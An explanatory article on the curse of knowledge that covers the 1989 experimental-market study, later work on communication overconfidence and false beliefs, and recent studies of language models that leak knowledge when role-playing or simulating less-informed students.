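# The curse of knowledge and explanation between minds of unequal capability

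## The 1989 experiment on predicting people who know less

The curse of knowledge is a bias in how people predict the thinking of others who know less. When people who know a fact guess what someone without it will think, they shift the guess toward what the fact implies. Teachers skip steps that seem obvious only to someone who already knows the subject, and engineers write manuals that are hard for non-engineers to follow. The idea comes up in discussions of teaching, product design and, more recently, AI.

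The economists Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber named the bias in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989), on a suggestion from the decision researcher Robin Hogarth, and measured it with money at stake. They were testing an assumption that economists usually made about deals with asymmetric information, where one side knows more than the other. The assumption was that the better-informed side can work out what the other side will think, so that the seller of a faulty car, for example, knows how the car looks to a buyer who has not heard about the faults.

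Psychologists already had evidence against this, mainly from hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable a known outcome was. But an economist had reasons to discount it. The subjects in those studies had no money at stake and never found out how wrong they were. They also made their judgments alone. In a market, a few clear-headed traders might set the price for everyone. Camerer and colleagues designed their experiment to test each of these objections.

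### Forecasting a forecast

An information set is everything a forecaster knows that bears on the question. Call the smaller set I₀ and the larger one I₁, where I₁ contains all of I₀ and something more. If X is the quantity to forecast, then E(X | I₀) is the best forecast anyone can make from the smaller set, and E(X | I₁) is the best forecast from the larger. The curse concerns a forecast of a forecast, written E[E(X | I₀) | I₁]: what a person with I₁ expects a person with I₀ to predict. A standard result in probability, the law of iterated expectations, fixes the right answer:

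E[E(X | I₀) | I₁] = E(X | I₀)

Anyone predicting a less-informed person's forecast should leave out whatever that person does not know. The better-informed person has all of the other's information, I₀, and can use it to redo the same calculation. The extra knowledge does not change the result of that calculation.

Camerer and colleagues modeled the failure to do this as a weighted average:

predicted judgment = w × informed forecast + (1 − w) × uninformed forecast

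The bias weight w measures the size of the curse. It is 0 when the predictor sets private knowledge aside completely, as the law requires, and 1 when the predictor acts as if everyone shared that knowledge. It equals the distance between the prediction and the uninformed forecast, divided by the distance between the informed and uninformed forecasts.

One company in the experiment, the chemicals and energy producer Diamond Shamrock, earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. Suppose, using two invented numbers, that students who saw only the figures up to 1979 forecast $3.46 for 1980 on average, and that a student who knows the true 1980 figure guesses they forecast $3.58. The informed forecast is the actual $3.66, since someone who knows the result doesn't need to predict it. The guess is 12 cents above the uninformed forecast, and the informed forecast is 20 cents above it, so w =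 12/20 = 0.6.

The Diamond Shamrock report also suggests how the error might arise. It mentioned that buying a coal company had cut 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share, and that the effect should be smaller in 1980. The same page warned of a recession and of falling chemical sales. The remark about the coal company stands out only to a reader who knows that earnings then rose by about 30 cents. That reader can easily suppose that anyone careful would have added the 30 cents back and predicted earnings near $3.67 a share.

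### The design

Camerer and colleagues first gave 51 students at the Wharton business school short reports on eight real but little-known companies. Each report had a decade of earnings and an analyst's comments written in January 1980, but left the 1980 earnings blank. The students forecast the missing earnings and received $1 for each forecast within 10 percent of the actual figure.

Two months later, two groups of nine other Wharton students received the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in. For each company, they traded an asset that paid a dividend equal to the first group's average forecast. The actual earnings, which every trader could see, therefore did not affect the asset's value. The closest real-world case is an investment bank pricing shares for investors who have read only the prospectus.

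Each trader started a period with two assets and $50 in cash, and called out bids and offers in an open auction. Traders could also sell assets they did not own, so an unbiased trader who thought the price too high could keep selling to push it down. There were two trading periods per company. Before, between and after these periods, the traders also wrote down estimates of the first group's forecast and earned 25 cents for each estimate within 10 percent of it.

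The experimenters had students at the University of Chicago make the same guesses without trading, to separate the effect of the market from the effects of money and practice.

| Group | Knew 1980 earnings? | Task | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wharton forecasters | No | Forecast 1980 earnings | 51 |
| Wharton traders | Yes | Trade, and guess the forecasters' average | Two markets of 9 |
| Chicago, incentives | Yes | Guess the average alone, for money | 19 |
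| Chicago, incentives and feedback | Yes | The same, learning the right answer after each guess | 13 |
| Chicago controls | No | Guess the average alone | 17 without feedback, 14 with |

The controls rule out the possibility that students in Chicago were simply bad at guessing what students in Philadelphia think. Without the 1980 figure, their guesses scattered randomly around the Wharton forecasts, and only people who had seen the figure showed the bias.

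### What the traders and judges did

Prices settled between the uninformed forecast and the true earnings. The estimates were precise, with standard errors of a penny or two, and Camerer and colleagues firmly rejected both w = 0 and w = 1. Risk aversion could not explain the pattern, because it would lower all prices. The true earnings were above the forecast for some companies and below it for others, and prices were biased toward the true earnings in both cases.

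Chicago students who received feedback, learning the right answer after every guess, were about as biased overall as those who did not. This is the weakest of the results, because 13 people making eight guesses each may be too few to reveal a modest benefit, and because the feedback group did clearly better for one company but worse for others.

Traders' final estimates were roughly half as biased as those of people who judged alone, though the reduction was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. Trading also seems to have moved people toward the right answer. Prices were less biased in the second period than in the first in 11 of the 13 possible comparisons, and of the 131 times a trader's own estimate shifted clearly toward or away from the right answer, 83 were toward it. The traders came from Wharton and the solitary judges from Chicago, so the two groups may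 have differed in more than the presence of a market. The Chicago controls were unbiased, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

The market may have reduced the bias because less biased traders were more active. Camerer and colleagues found that about 56 percent of bids, offers and deals came from people less biased than the median trader. The traders also had some idea of how biased they were relative to others, since the ranks they predicted for themselves afterwards correlated well with their actual ranks. The more accurate people may therefore have traded more actively and influenced the others. The usual explanation, that irrational traders go broke, fits poorly because nobody was likely to go broke in this experiment. The explanation based on activity is plausible but tentative, because the effect is small and, in one of the two markets, a trader's accuracy in guessing the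 forecasts had no relation to trading profit.

### How strong the curse was

In the 1989 experiment, informed people could simulate uninformed ones to some extent, but they did not completely ignore their private information. Summaries often make this result sound absolute. Collins, in *Asymmetric information and the curse of knowledge*, part of a text on behavioral economics, describes people as "unable to ignore their private information", and the abstract of the 1989 paper uses almost the same words. This wording is strictly correct, but readers can easily take it to mean that informed people cannot simulate uninformed ones at all.

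Madarász (2012), in *Information Projection*, puts the 1989 bias at about 60 percent for individual judgments and 30 percent for market prices. On a 20-cent gap like the one in the invented example, someone judging alone would be off by 12 cents and a market price by 6 cents, so both would get partway to the right answer. Madarász, Danz and Wang (2018), in *The Biases of Others*, also found that people only partly credited others with their own information. People expected others to make the same mistake about them, but underestimated how much.

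The weight w is an imperfect measure of how much knowledge people think they share. Madarász calls the weighted average an incomplete model because it describes only the average forecast, not the beliefs behind it. Suppose an asset's return turns out to be 3/4. Someone with no information, who thinks every return between 0 and 1 equally likely, forecasts 1/2. Someone who has learned that the return is either 0 or 3/4, with equal chances, forecasts 3/8, which is further from the truth even though this person knows more. A predictor who knows the return and overestimates what an ignorant person has learned could therefore guess *lower* than 1/2, which would make w negative. Madarász's own model describes what the predictor thinks the other person has seen. If another person has seen some fact with probability p, a biased predictor who has seen it puts that probability at (1 − ρ)p + ρ, where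 ρ runs from 0 (no bias) to 1 (certainty that the other person has seen it). Both models fit the 1989 data, but w is a better description of how far predictions moved in that experiment than of what the predictors believed.

### Bad for the owner, sometimes good for the market

Extra information can hurt people if they cannot fully disregard it. Standard economic theory assumes they always can, and so concludes that it never hurts. A trader who bids $3.58 for an asset that will pay $3.46 loses 12 cents because of accurate information. Camerer and colleagues point to bargaining experiments with a similar result. One player knows how much money there is to divide and the other does not, so the informed player does best by making the same offer whatever the amount. But informed players offer more when there is more to divide, which gives away part of their advantage.

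The same mistake can make a market work better. In the classic used-car example, buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones and will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars withdraw and some worthwhile sales never happen. If sellers partly assume that buyers can see a car's quality as they do, the owner of a bad car asks less than he could get, because the faults feel obvious to him. Prices then partly reflect quality that buyers can't check, and the outcome moves closer to what it would be if everyone had full information. Camerer and colleagues present this as an implication of the bias, but their experiment didn't test it because it had no buyers of this kind.

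### Paying for information that hurts

The traders of 1989 had no choice about seeing the true earnings. If people knew that such information would mislead them, they could avoid it, and the curse would matter less. Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, tested whether they do. (This Weber is Roberto, not Martin.)

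In the first experiment, 14 students tried to solve a puzzle within ten minutes, and 99 others predicted how long one of them would take. The solvers spent 422 seconds on average, counting those who never finished. Predictors who had not seen the solution guessed 281 seconds on average, and those who had seen it guessed 216. Both groups were too optimistic, the informed predictors more so. The informed predictors also earned less, $1.46 against $1.77, a marginally significant difference. Another 53 students then chose which kind of predictor to tie their own pay to, and 33 of them picked an informed one. That majority was also only marginally significant, but it fits the students' stated expectations, since on average they thought the informed predictors would earn more.

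In the second experiment, sixty-six business students watched clips that flickered between two nearly identical pictures, and guessed what share of their uninformed classmates would spot the difference. The true share was 20 percent. On average, students guessed 30 percent when they had not been told the difference, and 58 percent for a clip where they had. For one clip, each student could give up a 50-cent bonus to learn the difference first. The nineteen who did guessed 55 percent on average, and none of them earned anything from the prediction, while those who kept the bonus earned $1.49 on average.

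People do seem to learn to stop buying the extra information. When Loewenstein and colleagues had a new group choose repeatedly between informed and uninformed guessers, the share paying extra for an informed one fell from 34 percent in the fourth round to 19 percent in the sixth, once the students could see the true percentages. Camerer had earlier auctioned the 1980 earnings figures from the original experiment to 18 subjects. Most bid for them at first, but after four rounds very few did, and some wanted to be paid to look. The Chicago students already had the figures and failed to learn to discount them, which seems to be harder than turning them down. In his 1992 review, *The Rationality of Prices and Volume in Experimental Markets*, Camerer similarly concludes that markets often reduce individual errors without eliminating them.

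Loewenstein and colleagues limit how far they generalize their result. All their tasks required an insight, which looks obvious once someone points it out. But with trivia questions, seeing a surprising answer often improves the prediction, because the reader can infer that few people will have known it.

### Information gaps and capability gaps

The traders and forecasters in the 1989 experiment came from one pool of students with similar training and read the same reports, but the traders had one extra number. This is an *information gap*, a difference in which facts two agents have when their reasoning ability is equal. A *capability gap* is a difference in what two agents can work out from the same facts. Madarász's example of radiologists includes both gaps. Good and bad radiologists looking at the same X-ray differ in capability, because the good ones hardly ever miss a visible tumor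 and the bad ones often do. A later evaluator who knows where the tumor was has more information than either, and tends to mistake this information gap for a lack of skill in the radiologist.

The 1989 model does not account for differences in ability. Both forecasts in its formula are the best possible given the information, so the traders could solve their task by covering the box and forecasting as if it were empty. A strong chess player predicting a beginner's move sees the same board as the beginner and has no extra information to ignore. The strong player has to know how beginners go wrong, a kind of knowledge the traders did not need. The same applies to an AI system that reasons better than the people supervising it.

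The picture task accidentally produced the closest thing in these experiments to a capability gap. Thirteen of the 66 students spotted the difference unaided, in clips where most of their classmates missed it. On average, they guessed that 63 percent of their classmates would see it too, which was at least as far off as the guesses of students who had read the answer. But thirteen is a small sample, and by the time these students guessed, they also knew a fact that the others didn't.

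## Misjudging how well one is understood

The traders in the 1989 experiment predicted what other people would think but did not have to explain anything to them. Someone who writes a manual or teaches a class has to predict instead whether the audience will understand. Psychologists have tested that prediction separately, and the evidence is mixed on whether the curse of knowledge explains people's errors.

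### Tapping out a tune

The best-known test comes from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral dissertation at Stanford, *The rocky road from actions to intentions*. Newton had people tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table and predict whether a listener could name it. Tappers expected about half the listeners to succeed, but almost none did.

Most readers know the study through retellings, which differ a little. In the version by the business writers Chip and Dan Heath, reprinted in The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*, each tapper chose from a list of 25 songs such as "Happy Birthday to You", and listeners named three of the 120 songs tapped, or 2.5 percent. Other accounts give 3 percent. A listener who picked titles from the list at random would have got 4 percent right, so on either figure the taps conveyed almost nothing.

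A trader who knew a company's earnings could at least try to redo the forecast without that number. The tapper's problem is harder, because the tune plays in the tapper's head during the tapping and there is no obvious way to hear only the knocks, as the listener does. The tapper also has to judge both what the listener knows and how good the message is.

The gap between 50 and 2.5 percent doesn't show how much of the error comes from hearing the tune. Few people have tried to recognize a tapped song, so someone who didn't know which song it was might also guess 50 percent, and when the true rate is close to zero, almost any wrong guess is too high. The error is clearly an overestimate, as Bernstein, Wilson and colleagues (2012) also describe it, but the unusual difficulty of the task probably makes it larger.

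### Speakers and listeners

Keysar and Henly used ordinary speech instead in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002). In each of 40 pairs, a speaker read 16 ambiguous sentences aloud and tried to convey one particular meaning of each. Twelve had ambiguous grammar, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", where either person might have the gun. The other four contained an ambiguous word, such as "letter". The speakers knew in advance that the sentences were ambiguous.

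Listeners misunderstood 39 percent of the time, according to a University of Chicago news report by Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*. The report's other figures fit together if speakers thought they had been understood in 46 percent of the cases where they had not, and thought they had failed in 12 percent of the cases where they had succeeded. Speakers then expected to succeed about 72 percent of the time and actually succeeded 61 percent of the time. (The news report itself describes the 46 percent as the share of speakers' confident judgments that were wrong. That would require more misunderstandings than there were. The share works out at about a quarter.)

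A second experiment makes these results harder to attribute to the curse of knowledge. Keysar and Henly played recordings of the pairs to observers who, like the speakers, knew the intended meaning, and asked them what the listeners had understood. The observers did not systematically overestimate the listeners' understanding. Keysar's explanation is that the effort of speaking makes it hard for speakers to notice how unclear they are being. He also compares them to lottery players who think their chances are better if they pick the numbers themselves. Speakers overestimated less when the ambiguity lay in a single word. This fits Keysar's account because, as Henly points out, they seemed to realize that intonation couldn't help there.

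Lau and colleagues (2022), in *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, found another pattern that the curse cannot explain. They paired 240 native speakers of Mandarin and sat each pair back to back. One partner said 12 phrases, each with four possible meanings, and tried to convey one of them by voice alone. For example, "What have you been up to?" could express anger at someone who was late or suspicion of an affair. Both partners had an incentive to succeed. The researchers then played the recordings to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese but had the phrases and their possible meanings in English.

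| Test | Success the sender expected | Actual success | Success listeners thought they had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's tapped songs | About 50% | 2.5 to 3% | – |
| Keysar and Henly, ambiguous sentences | About 72% | 61% | – |
| Lau and colleagues, shared language | 70% | 44% | 85% |
| Lau and colleagues, no shared language | 50% | 35% | 65% |

Listeners misjudged understanding more than speakers did, even though they had no private knowledge of the intended meaning. Something more general, such as overconfidence, must explain their error, and it may explain some of the speakers' error too. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (Ren et al., 2026) found that Italian listeners overestimated their understanding more with Spanish than with a distant Chinese dialect, because the closer language made them more confident.

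Listeners in the 2022 experiment could not ask questions, so Lau and colleagues apply their results directly to emails, lectures and other one-way messages, and only tentatively to conversation, where people can notice and repair a misunderstanding. But they also cite a field study of hospital shift changes in which doctors could talk freely. For 60 percent of patients, the incoming doctor missed what the departing doctor considered most important, yet both doctors rated the handover as good.

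### Errors with other names

Hindsight bias is about outcomes. Someone who gave a candidate a 40 percent chance before an election may remember, after the candidate wins, having said 60 percent. The forecaster is misjudging what they themselves knew earlier, rather than what someone else knows. Hindsight bias can contribute to the curse of knowledge, because a person who thinks "I would have known that" may assume that others would have known it too.

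The expert's blind spot is a teacher's failure to see what makes a subject hard for beginners. A teacher who is fluent in algebra may go straight from 3x + 6 = 12 to x = 2 without noticing the two skipped steps. The students can see the same equation but lack practice, so much of the difference between them and the teacher is a capability gap. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, list several studies in which teachers of various subjects and age groups overpredicted what their students knew, and suggest that the teachers' own knowledge may be the reason. Teachers may also overpredict because they like to think that their lessons worked.

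Errors about false beliefs are best known in young children. A child sees someone move a toy while its owner is out of the room, and expects the owner to look in the new place. Birch and Bloom, in *Children Are Cursed*, proposed that the curse of knowledge is at least part of the cause. They tested children aged three to five and found that the younger ones were more biased by what they knew. The bias appeared only when the children knew more than the other person. When they knew less, they did not assume that the other person was equally ignorant, as they would have if they simply thought everyone's mind was like their own. Birch and Bloom later tested adults for the same bias, using a task that other researchers have since adapted for language models.

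### Where will Vicki look?

In *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007), Birch and Bloom told students about a girl, Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container and then rearranges all four, putting the red one where the blue one had been. The students estimated the probability that Vicki would look first in each container. Vicki has no reason to think the violin has moved, so blue is the best answer, although she might go to the old spot out of habit and open the red one.

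Some students read that Denise had moved the violin to the red container, some that she had moved it to the purple one, and some only that it was in "another container". Students who knew it was in the red container gave red 34 percent on average, while those who did not know where it was gave red 23 percent. The students who knew it was in red also gave blue less, 59 percent compared with 71. Knowing that the violin was in the purple container had no significant effect, and Birch and Bloom concluded that knowledge biases adults only when it points to somewhere the other person might plausibly look. The evidence for that conclusion was weak from the start, because ratings for purple may have been too low to show much of a difference.

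The gap of 11 percentage points corresponds to an effect size (d) of 0.47, meaning that the two group averages differ by 0.47 times the typical spread of individual answers. This is surprisingly large for university students, since similar effects in three- and four-year-olds are only somewhat larger, at 0.55 to 0.59. Each group had only about 50 students.

Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran the task seven more times with a total of 3,074 people. They had wanted to use it to measure how well individual adults reason about other minds, and kept running it after the first attempt failed to show the effect. Six of the seven experiments had results in the original direction, but only two reached statistical significance. The pooled effect was d = 0.20, or about 5 percentage points. Averaged over all seven experiments, people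 who knew where the violin was did not assign the blue container a significantly lower probability than people who didn't.

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt used a common rule that a replication fails if the original study would have had less than 33 percent power to detect an effect as small as the one the replication found. With groups of about 50, the original would have had about 17 percent power to detect d = 0.20. A reliable test would need 394 people per group.

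Even this small effect may not come from knowing where the violin is. In one of the seven experiments, people who knew it was in the purple container also gave red a higher rating than the uninformed group did, 31 percent against 22. So did another group who read that Denise had rearranged the containers but read nothing about her moving the violin. In another experiment, knowing that the violin was in the purple container seemed to lower the rating for red. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt suggest that the task may partly measure how hard it is to keep two versions of events in mind, or how much the wording draws people's attention to Vicki's point of view. They doubt that an effect this small matters much in everyday life, and they note that adults in conversation quickly use what they know about each other's beliefs.

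### Why knowledge gets in the way

Psychologists have proposed two main mechanisms for the curse of knowledge. One is a failure to inhibit what comes to mind, so people don't suppress their knowledge enough when they think about someone who lacks it. The other is that an answer that comes quickly feels easy, and people take this feeling as a sign that others will find it easy too, even if it came quickly only because they learned it a few minutes ago.

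Tullis and Feder tested the inhibition account in four experiments with trivia questions. In the first, 131 students went through 40 questions three times. On each pass, they answered a question, saw the correct answer, and then estimated what percentage of other students would know it without having studied it. A separate group of 100 students had already answered the questions without studying them, which provided the true percentages for comparison.

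By the third round, the students' own accuracy had risen from 43 to 88 percent. Their estimates of others' accuracy were 9 percentage points too high on average in the first round and 12 points too high in the third. They also became slightly worse at telling easy questions from hard ones, as the correlation between their estimates and the true percentages fell from 0.55 to 0.49. These changes are small for so large a gain in knowledge, though the students had already seen each answer once before their first estimate.

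Tullis and Feder tested whether students relied too much on their own experience by comparing how closely each student's estimates followed that student's own accuracy and speed with how closely accuracy and speed tracked the questions' real difficulty. Students did rely on their own experience too much in the first round. As they learned the answers, that experience became less useful, because a student who gets nearly everything right in about four seconds can no longer tell from it which questions would stump a beginner. But their reliance on it fell even faster. If they had been failing to inhibit their own knowledge, their over-reliance should have grown as they learned. Tullis and Feder conclude that the main trouble is a lack of good clues about what others know.

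In the second experiment, students saw the correct answers to only half of the questions. Their overestimates grew only for that half, so learning the answers, and not just seeing the questions again, raised the estimates. Yet students ranked questions by difficulty more accurately when they had seen the answers, as Loewenstein and colleagues had noted about trivia. In the third experiment, students did not have to answer before estimating, and repeated exposure no longer made their estimates worse. This fits the idea that people mistake their own ease for general ease, since these students had no experience of answering quickly to judge from.

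Missing clues explain the poorer ranking better than they explain the inflated averages, because a person without clues should guess more erratically but not necessarily higher. Some influence from the person's own knowledge still seems necessary to explain why most errors are overestimates, whether that influence comes through ease, hindsight or something else.

What might help depends on the cause of the bias. If people only failed to suppress what they know, a warning or a reward might make them try harder, but Tullis and Feder cite earlier studies in which neither reduced the bias. Across their own four experiments, getting people to rely less on their own knowledge did not make their estimates more accurate either. An expert who lacks clues needs to see how beginners actually perform. That evidence probably has to concern the same material, because the Chicago students in 1989 gained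 little from learning the right answer for one company after another.

### One bias or several

If a single weakness caused all these errors, people prone to one should be prone to the others. The psychologist Daniel Bernstein gave hindsight and false-belief tasks to people from preschool to old age, and found no correlation between errors on the two. This suggests separate causes, but not strongly, because noisy measures can hide a real correlation. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt found the violin task too unreliable to compare individual adults, and other false-belief tasks may have the same problem.

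The most robust finding is that people who send a message overestimate how well others will understand it. This holds for tapped-out songs, ambiguous sentences and speech in a foreign language, although the overestimate ranges from about 11 percentage points to nearly 50 depending on the task. People who have just learned a fact also tend to overestimate how many others know it. Private knowledge has a small effect on how adults reason about false beliefs, and that effect may be partly due to the task used to measure it.

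"Curse of knowledge" probably best describes the direction of these errors, toward what the better-informed person knows, rather than a single process behind them. The clearest reason for caution is that Keysar and Henly's informed observers knew exactly what the speaker meant and still judged the listeners' understanding without a systematic bias. Knowing more than someone else is therefore not always enough to produce the error.

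## Language models simulating and informing people who know less

Language models now tutor students, play characters in games and stand in for pupils when teachers practice. The model usually knows more than the person it addresses or imitates, and researchers have started to describe some of its mistakes as a curse of knowledge. But judging what someone knows, imitating them and explaining something to them are different abilities. A model may correctly state that a child can't yet borrow in subtraction, and still solve a borrowing problem correctly when asked to answer as that child. A model that can both judge and imitate the child may still explain borrowing in a way the child doesn't follow. The curse of knowledge as described in 1989 is closest to a failure to judge what someone else knows, but most tests of models involve imitation.

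### Stating what someone else believes

GPT-5 passed Birch and Bloom's violin task without any sign of the human bias. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot ran the task on GPT-5 and two older OpenAI models for a paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 gave the blue container about 100 percent in every condition, whether or not it had read where the violin was. The older models did worse, but not because of the curse. GPT-4o-mini spread its percentages across the containers as if it had been asked where the violin might be. GPT-4o gave the blue container 43 percent when it didn't know the violin's new location and about 77 percent when it did, whereas the curse would have made the second figure lower than the first.

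Birch and Bloom published the task in 2007, so GPT-5 may have been trained on it. It was less accurate when Yongsatianchot asked it to predict how people would answer. It expected them to give the blue container 80 to 85 percent, but they had given it 59 to 71 percent. GPT-5's prediction was about halfway between people's real answers and its own. This looks like a curse of knowledge, but GPT-5 may simply have relied on the wrong studies. About half of its written reasoning cited research in which 80 to 90 percent of people choose the original container, and those studies typically used two containers instead of four.

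### Speaking as someone who could not hear

In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had language models play characters in a set of scenes. In one scene, two mechanics mention in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. A character who speaks no Spanish overhears them, and a companion asks the character what they said. The model playing the character receives the Spanish text and a description of the scene that lists the languages the character knows. In other scenes, the speech is in English but the description marks it as inaudible to the character.

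A model might mention a warehouse by chance, so Zhang wrote every scene in two versions that differ only in the hidden object and place. The net use score is the share of replies that name a fact from their own version minus the share that name one from the other version. Guesses are equally likely to match either version, so they cancel out.

Zhang tested 11 fairly small open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their net use was 67 percentage points for speech in a foreign language and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. When Zhang asked about the character's limits in a separate call, most of the models stated them correctly. In the scenes where they correctly said that the character couldn't understand the language, net use was still 68 points. In one reply, the character denied understanding the speech and then mentioned its topic: "I can't understand a word they're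 saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

Most proprietary models, which companies offer only through their own services, kept the secret. The table gives net use for the companion's most direct question, about what the speakers said. Open-weight models did worse on that question than on the others.

| Model | Speech in an unknown language | Speech marked inaudible |
|---|---|---|
| 11 open-weight models, average | 82 | 87 |
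| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (large, open-weight) | 71 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 |

When the character could hear and understand the speech, the proprietary models reported it about 99 percent of the time, so they weren't just refusing to talk. But good behavior sometimes depended on trivial details of the input. In a second set of scenes, Gemma-4-31B never revealed unheard speech at first, but its net use was 62 points after Zhang changed the layout of the scene description. Changing the layout, instructions, character description and question together raised net use from 0 to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from about 0 to 13 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Reasoning before replying helped one open-weight model a lot but did little for most of the others.

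Zhang's result partly resembles the 1989 one, because the model knows more than the character and most models, like the traders, can recognize this gap. But the traders were trying to predict accurately, while a model writing dialogue isn't predicting anything. Zhang suggests that the models are continuing a story as fiction usually does, since novels often tell the reader what a character missed. The open-weight models support this, as they leaked nearly as much when Zhang asked them to write the line as the scene's author (76 and 81 points). A storytelling habit explains that at least as well as a failure to imagine an ignorant listener. The two studies also use different measures. Net use counts replies, while a bias weight measures how far a prediction moved, so a net use of 67 points is not equivalent to a bias weight of 0.67.

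GLM-4.7-Flash stated in all 288 foreign-language scenes that the character understood. This was the closest result to a misjudgment of what someone else knows, but it may have come from misreading the scene description.

Hidden facts also affected what characters did. When four of the open-weight models chose where a character would search, changing the hidden fact shifted their choices by 49 to 63 points. Average net use of the hidden facts across four kinds of event fell from 61 points to zero when Zhang replaced each hidden event with what the character could observe, such as someone putting something away. The models still reported whatever the character was allowed to know. This remedy works only for an information gap, and only if the game's software has a correct record of who knows what.

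### Guessing what students find hard

Test designers would like models to estimate how hard a new question is, because trying it out on students is slow and expensive. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models to estimate the difficulty of questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the two parts of the SAT, the American college admission test. They then compared the estimates with the difficulty measured on real students.

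The average rank correlation between the models' difficulty estimates and the students' results was 0.28, where 1 would mean the same ordering of questions and 0 would mean no relation. GPT-4.1 did best at 0.44, ahead of the newer GPT-5 at 0.34. Correlations averaged 0.41 for SAT math and only 0.13 for the medical questions. The estimates also clustered toward the easy end, overestimating how well students would do.

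Li and colleagues describe part of this failure as a curse of knowledge, but the low correlation is no evidence of one. A model that underestimated every question's difficulty by the same amount would still rank the questions perfectly. The shift toward "easy" is more relevant, since it goes in the direction the curse would produce. But every model saw the correct answer along with the question, and without uninformed controls like those in the 1989 study, the answer's effect on the estimates is unknown. The curse also doesn't readily explain why Llama2-7B, which solved the fewest questions, ranked them worst, with a correlation of 0.04.

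Li and colleagues base their case mainly on the models' own test performance. For 70 percent of the medical questions that students found hardest, more than 90 percent of the models answered correctly. This is a large capability gap, but a model that solves a question easily doesn't necessarily expect others to solve it.

Newer results are somewhat better. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) report a correlation of 0.44 for Claude Opus 5 on 201 of the same medical questions, compared with 0.36 for GPT-5 on the full set of 667. They got about the same result from smaller open-weight models, mostly by having them judge which of two questions was harder.

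*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) contains the nearest equivalent to the 1989 task. It uses records of ten students who thought aloud while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. At each of 630 steps, GPT-4.1 estimated the chance that the student would get the next step right. The students succeeded about 36 percent of the time. GPT-4.1's average estimate was 69 percent when it saw only the student's last remark, and 83 percent when it also saw the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback.

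GPT-4.1 overestimated people who know less, as the curse of knowledge predicts. Borchers and colleagues compare this error to the expert's blind spot, but they didn't test whether GPT-4.1's knowledge of chemistry caused it. Two of their results raise doubts that it did. When GPT-4.1 gave a yes-or-no prediction instead of a probability, the overestimate shrank to 6 points with the short context and 20 with the long one, so much of the error may come from how the model uses numbers. WizardLM-2-7B, a much smaller model, gave probabilities even further above the students' results.

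### Playing a struggling pupil

Li and colleagues also told the models to answer the exam questions as a weak student would. Accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's accuracy on the SAT math questions fell from 92.4 to 91.4 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that the models can't set aside answers they already have. But their prompts said little about what a weak student is like and included no examples of students' mistakes, so the models may simply not have followed the role.

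*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studies pupils with much more detailed roles, in a system where teachers practice on simulated children. One of these children, Raphael, always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so he gets 351 for 325 − 74. In one example, a teacher asks how many apples remain if you take 30 from 325. Raphael should write it down and get 315, but the model gives the correct answer, 295. Xu and colleagues call it competence leakage when a model shows knowledge or skill that the person it is simulating lacks.

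Xu and colleagues examined 130 conversations in which human annotators had found at least one departure from the simulated child's profile. Knowledge the child shouldn't have had accounted for 67 percent of the departures in the subtraction task, 55 percent in a science task and 37 percent in a first-grade adding task. In another 8 to 12 percent, the child noticed a mistake it shouldn't have noticed or learned something it shouldn't have learned. Because the researchers chose only conversations that contained departures, these figures don't measure how often simulated pupils show knowledge they shouldn't have.

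They then replayed cases of leakage to see if it would happen again. GPT-5.3-chat, which had produced the original replies, broke the profile in 62 percent of cases when given the teacher's subtraction question on its own, and in 70 to 90 percent when the earlier conversation was included. More capable models generally leaked less. More reasoning didn't reliably help. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 leaked slightly less on single questions but slightly more in conversations.

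A test that asks one question at a time can therefore make a simulated pupil look more faithful than it is. But this failure resembles the 1989 bias less than the chemistry predictions do. Raphael's profile spells out his faulty method, so the model only has to follow instructions, not work out how a child thinks. Xu and colleagues suggest that the demands of a conversation compete with those instructions, because a teacher's questions prompt the helpful, correct answers that the model is trained to favor.

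### Whether a model can "unknow"

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, argue that such failures come from a "competence paradox," in which a model trained to be good at nearly everything has to imitate someone who is not. In their view, a model cannot "unknow" what it has learned, so its expert knowledge shapes its imitation of a beginner. They want designers to specify in advance what a simulated student knows, which misconceptions produce its errors, and how teaching changes it.

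Models may be able to imitate ignorance even if they can't unknow things. People can't forget on command either, but a good teacher can show how a beginner would get a sum wrong. The proprietary models in Zhang's experiment correctly translated the foreign speech in over 90 percent of tests, yet most of them kept the translation out of the character's dialogue. That is good evidence against the paradox for single facts. Lack of a skill is harder to imitate, because the model has to replace correct reasoning with a particular kind of faulty reasoning, not just hide the answer.

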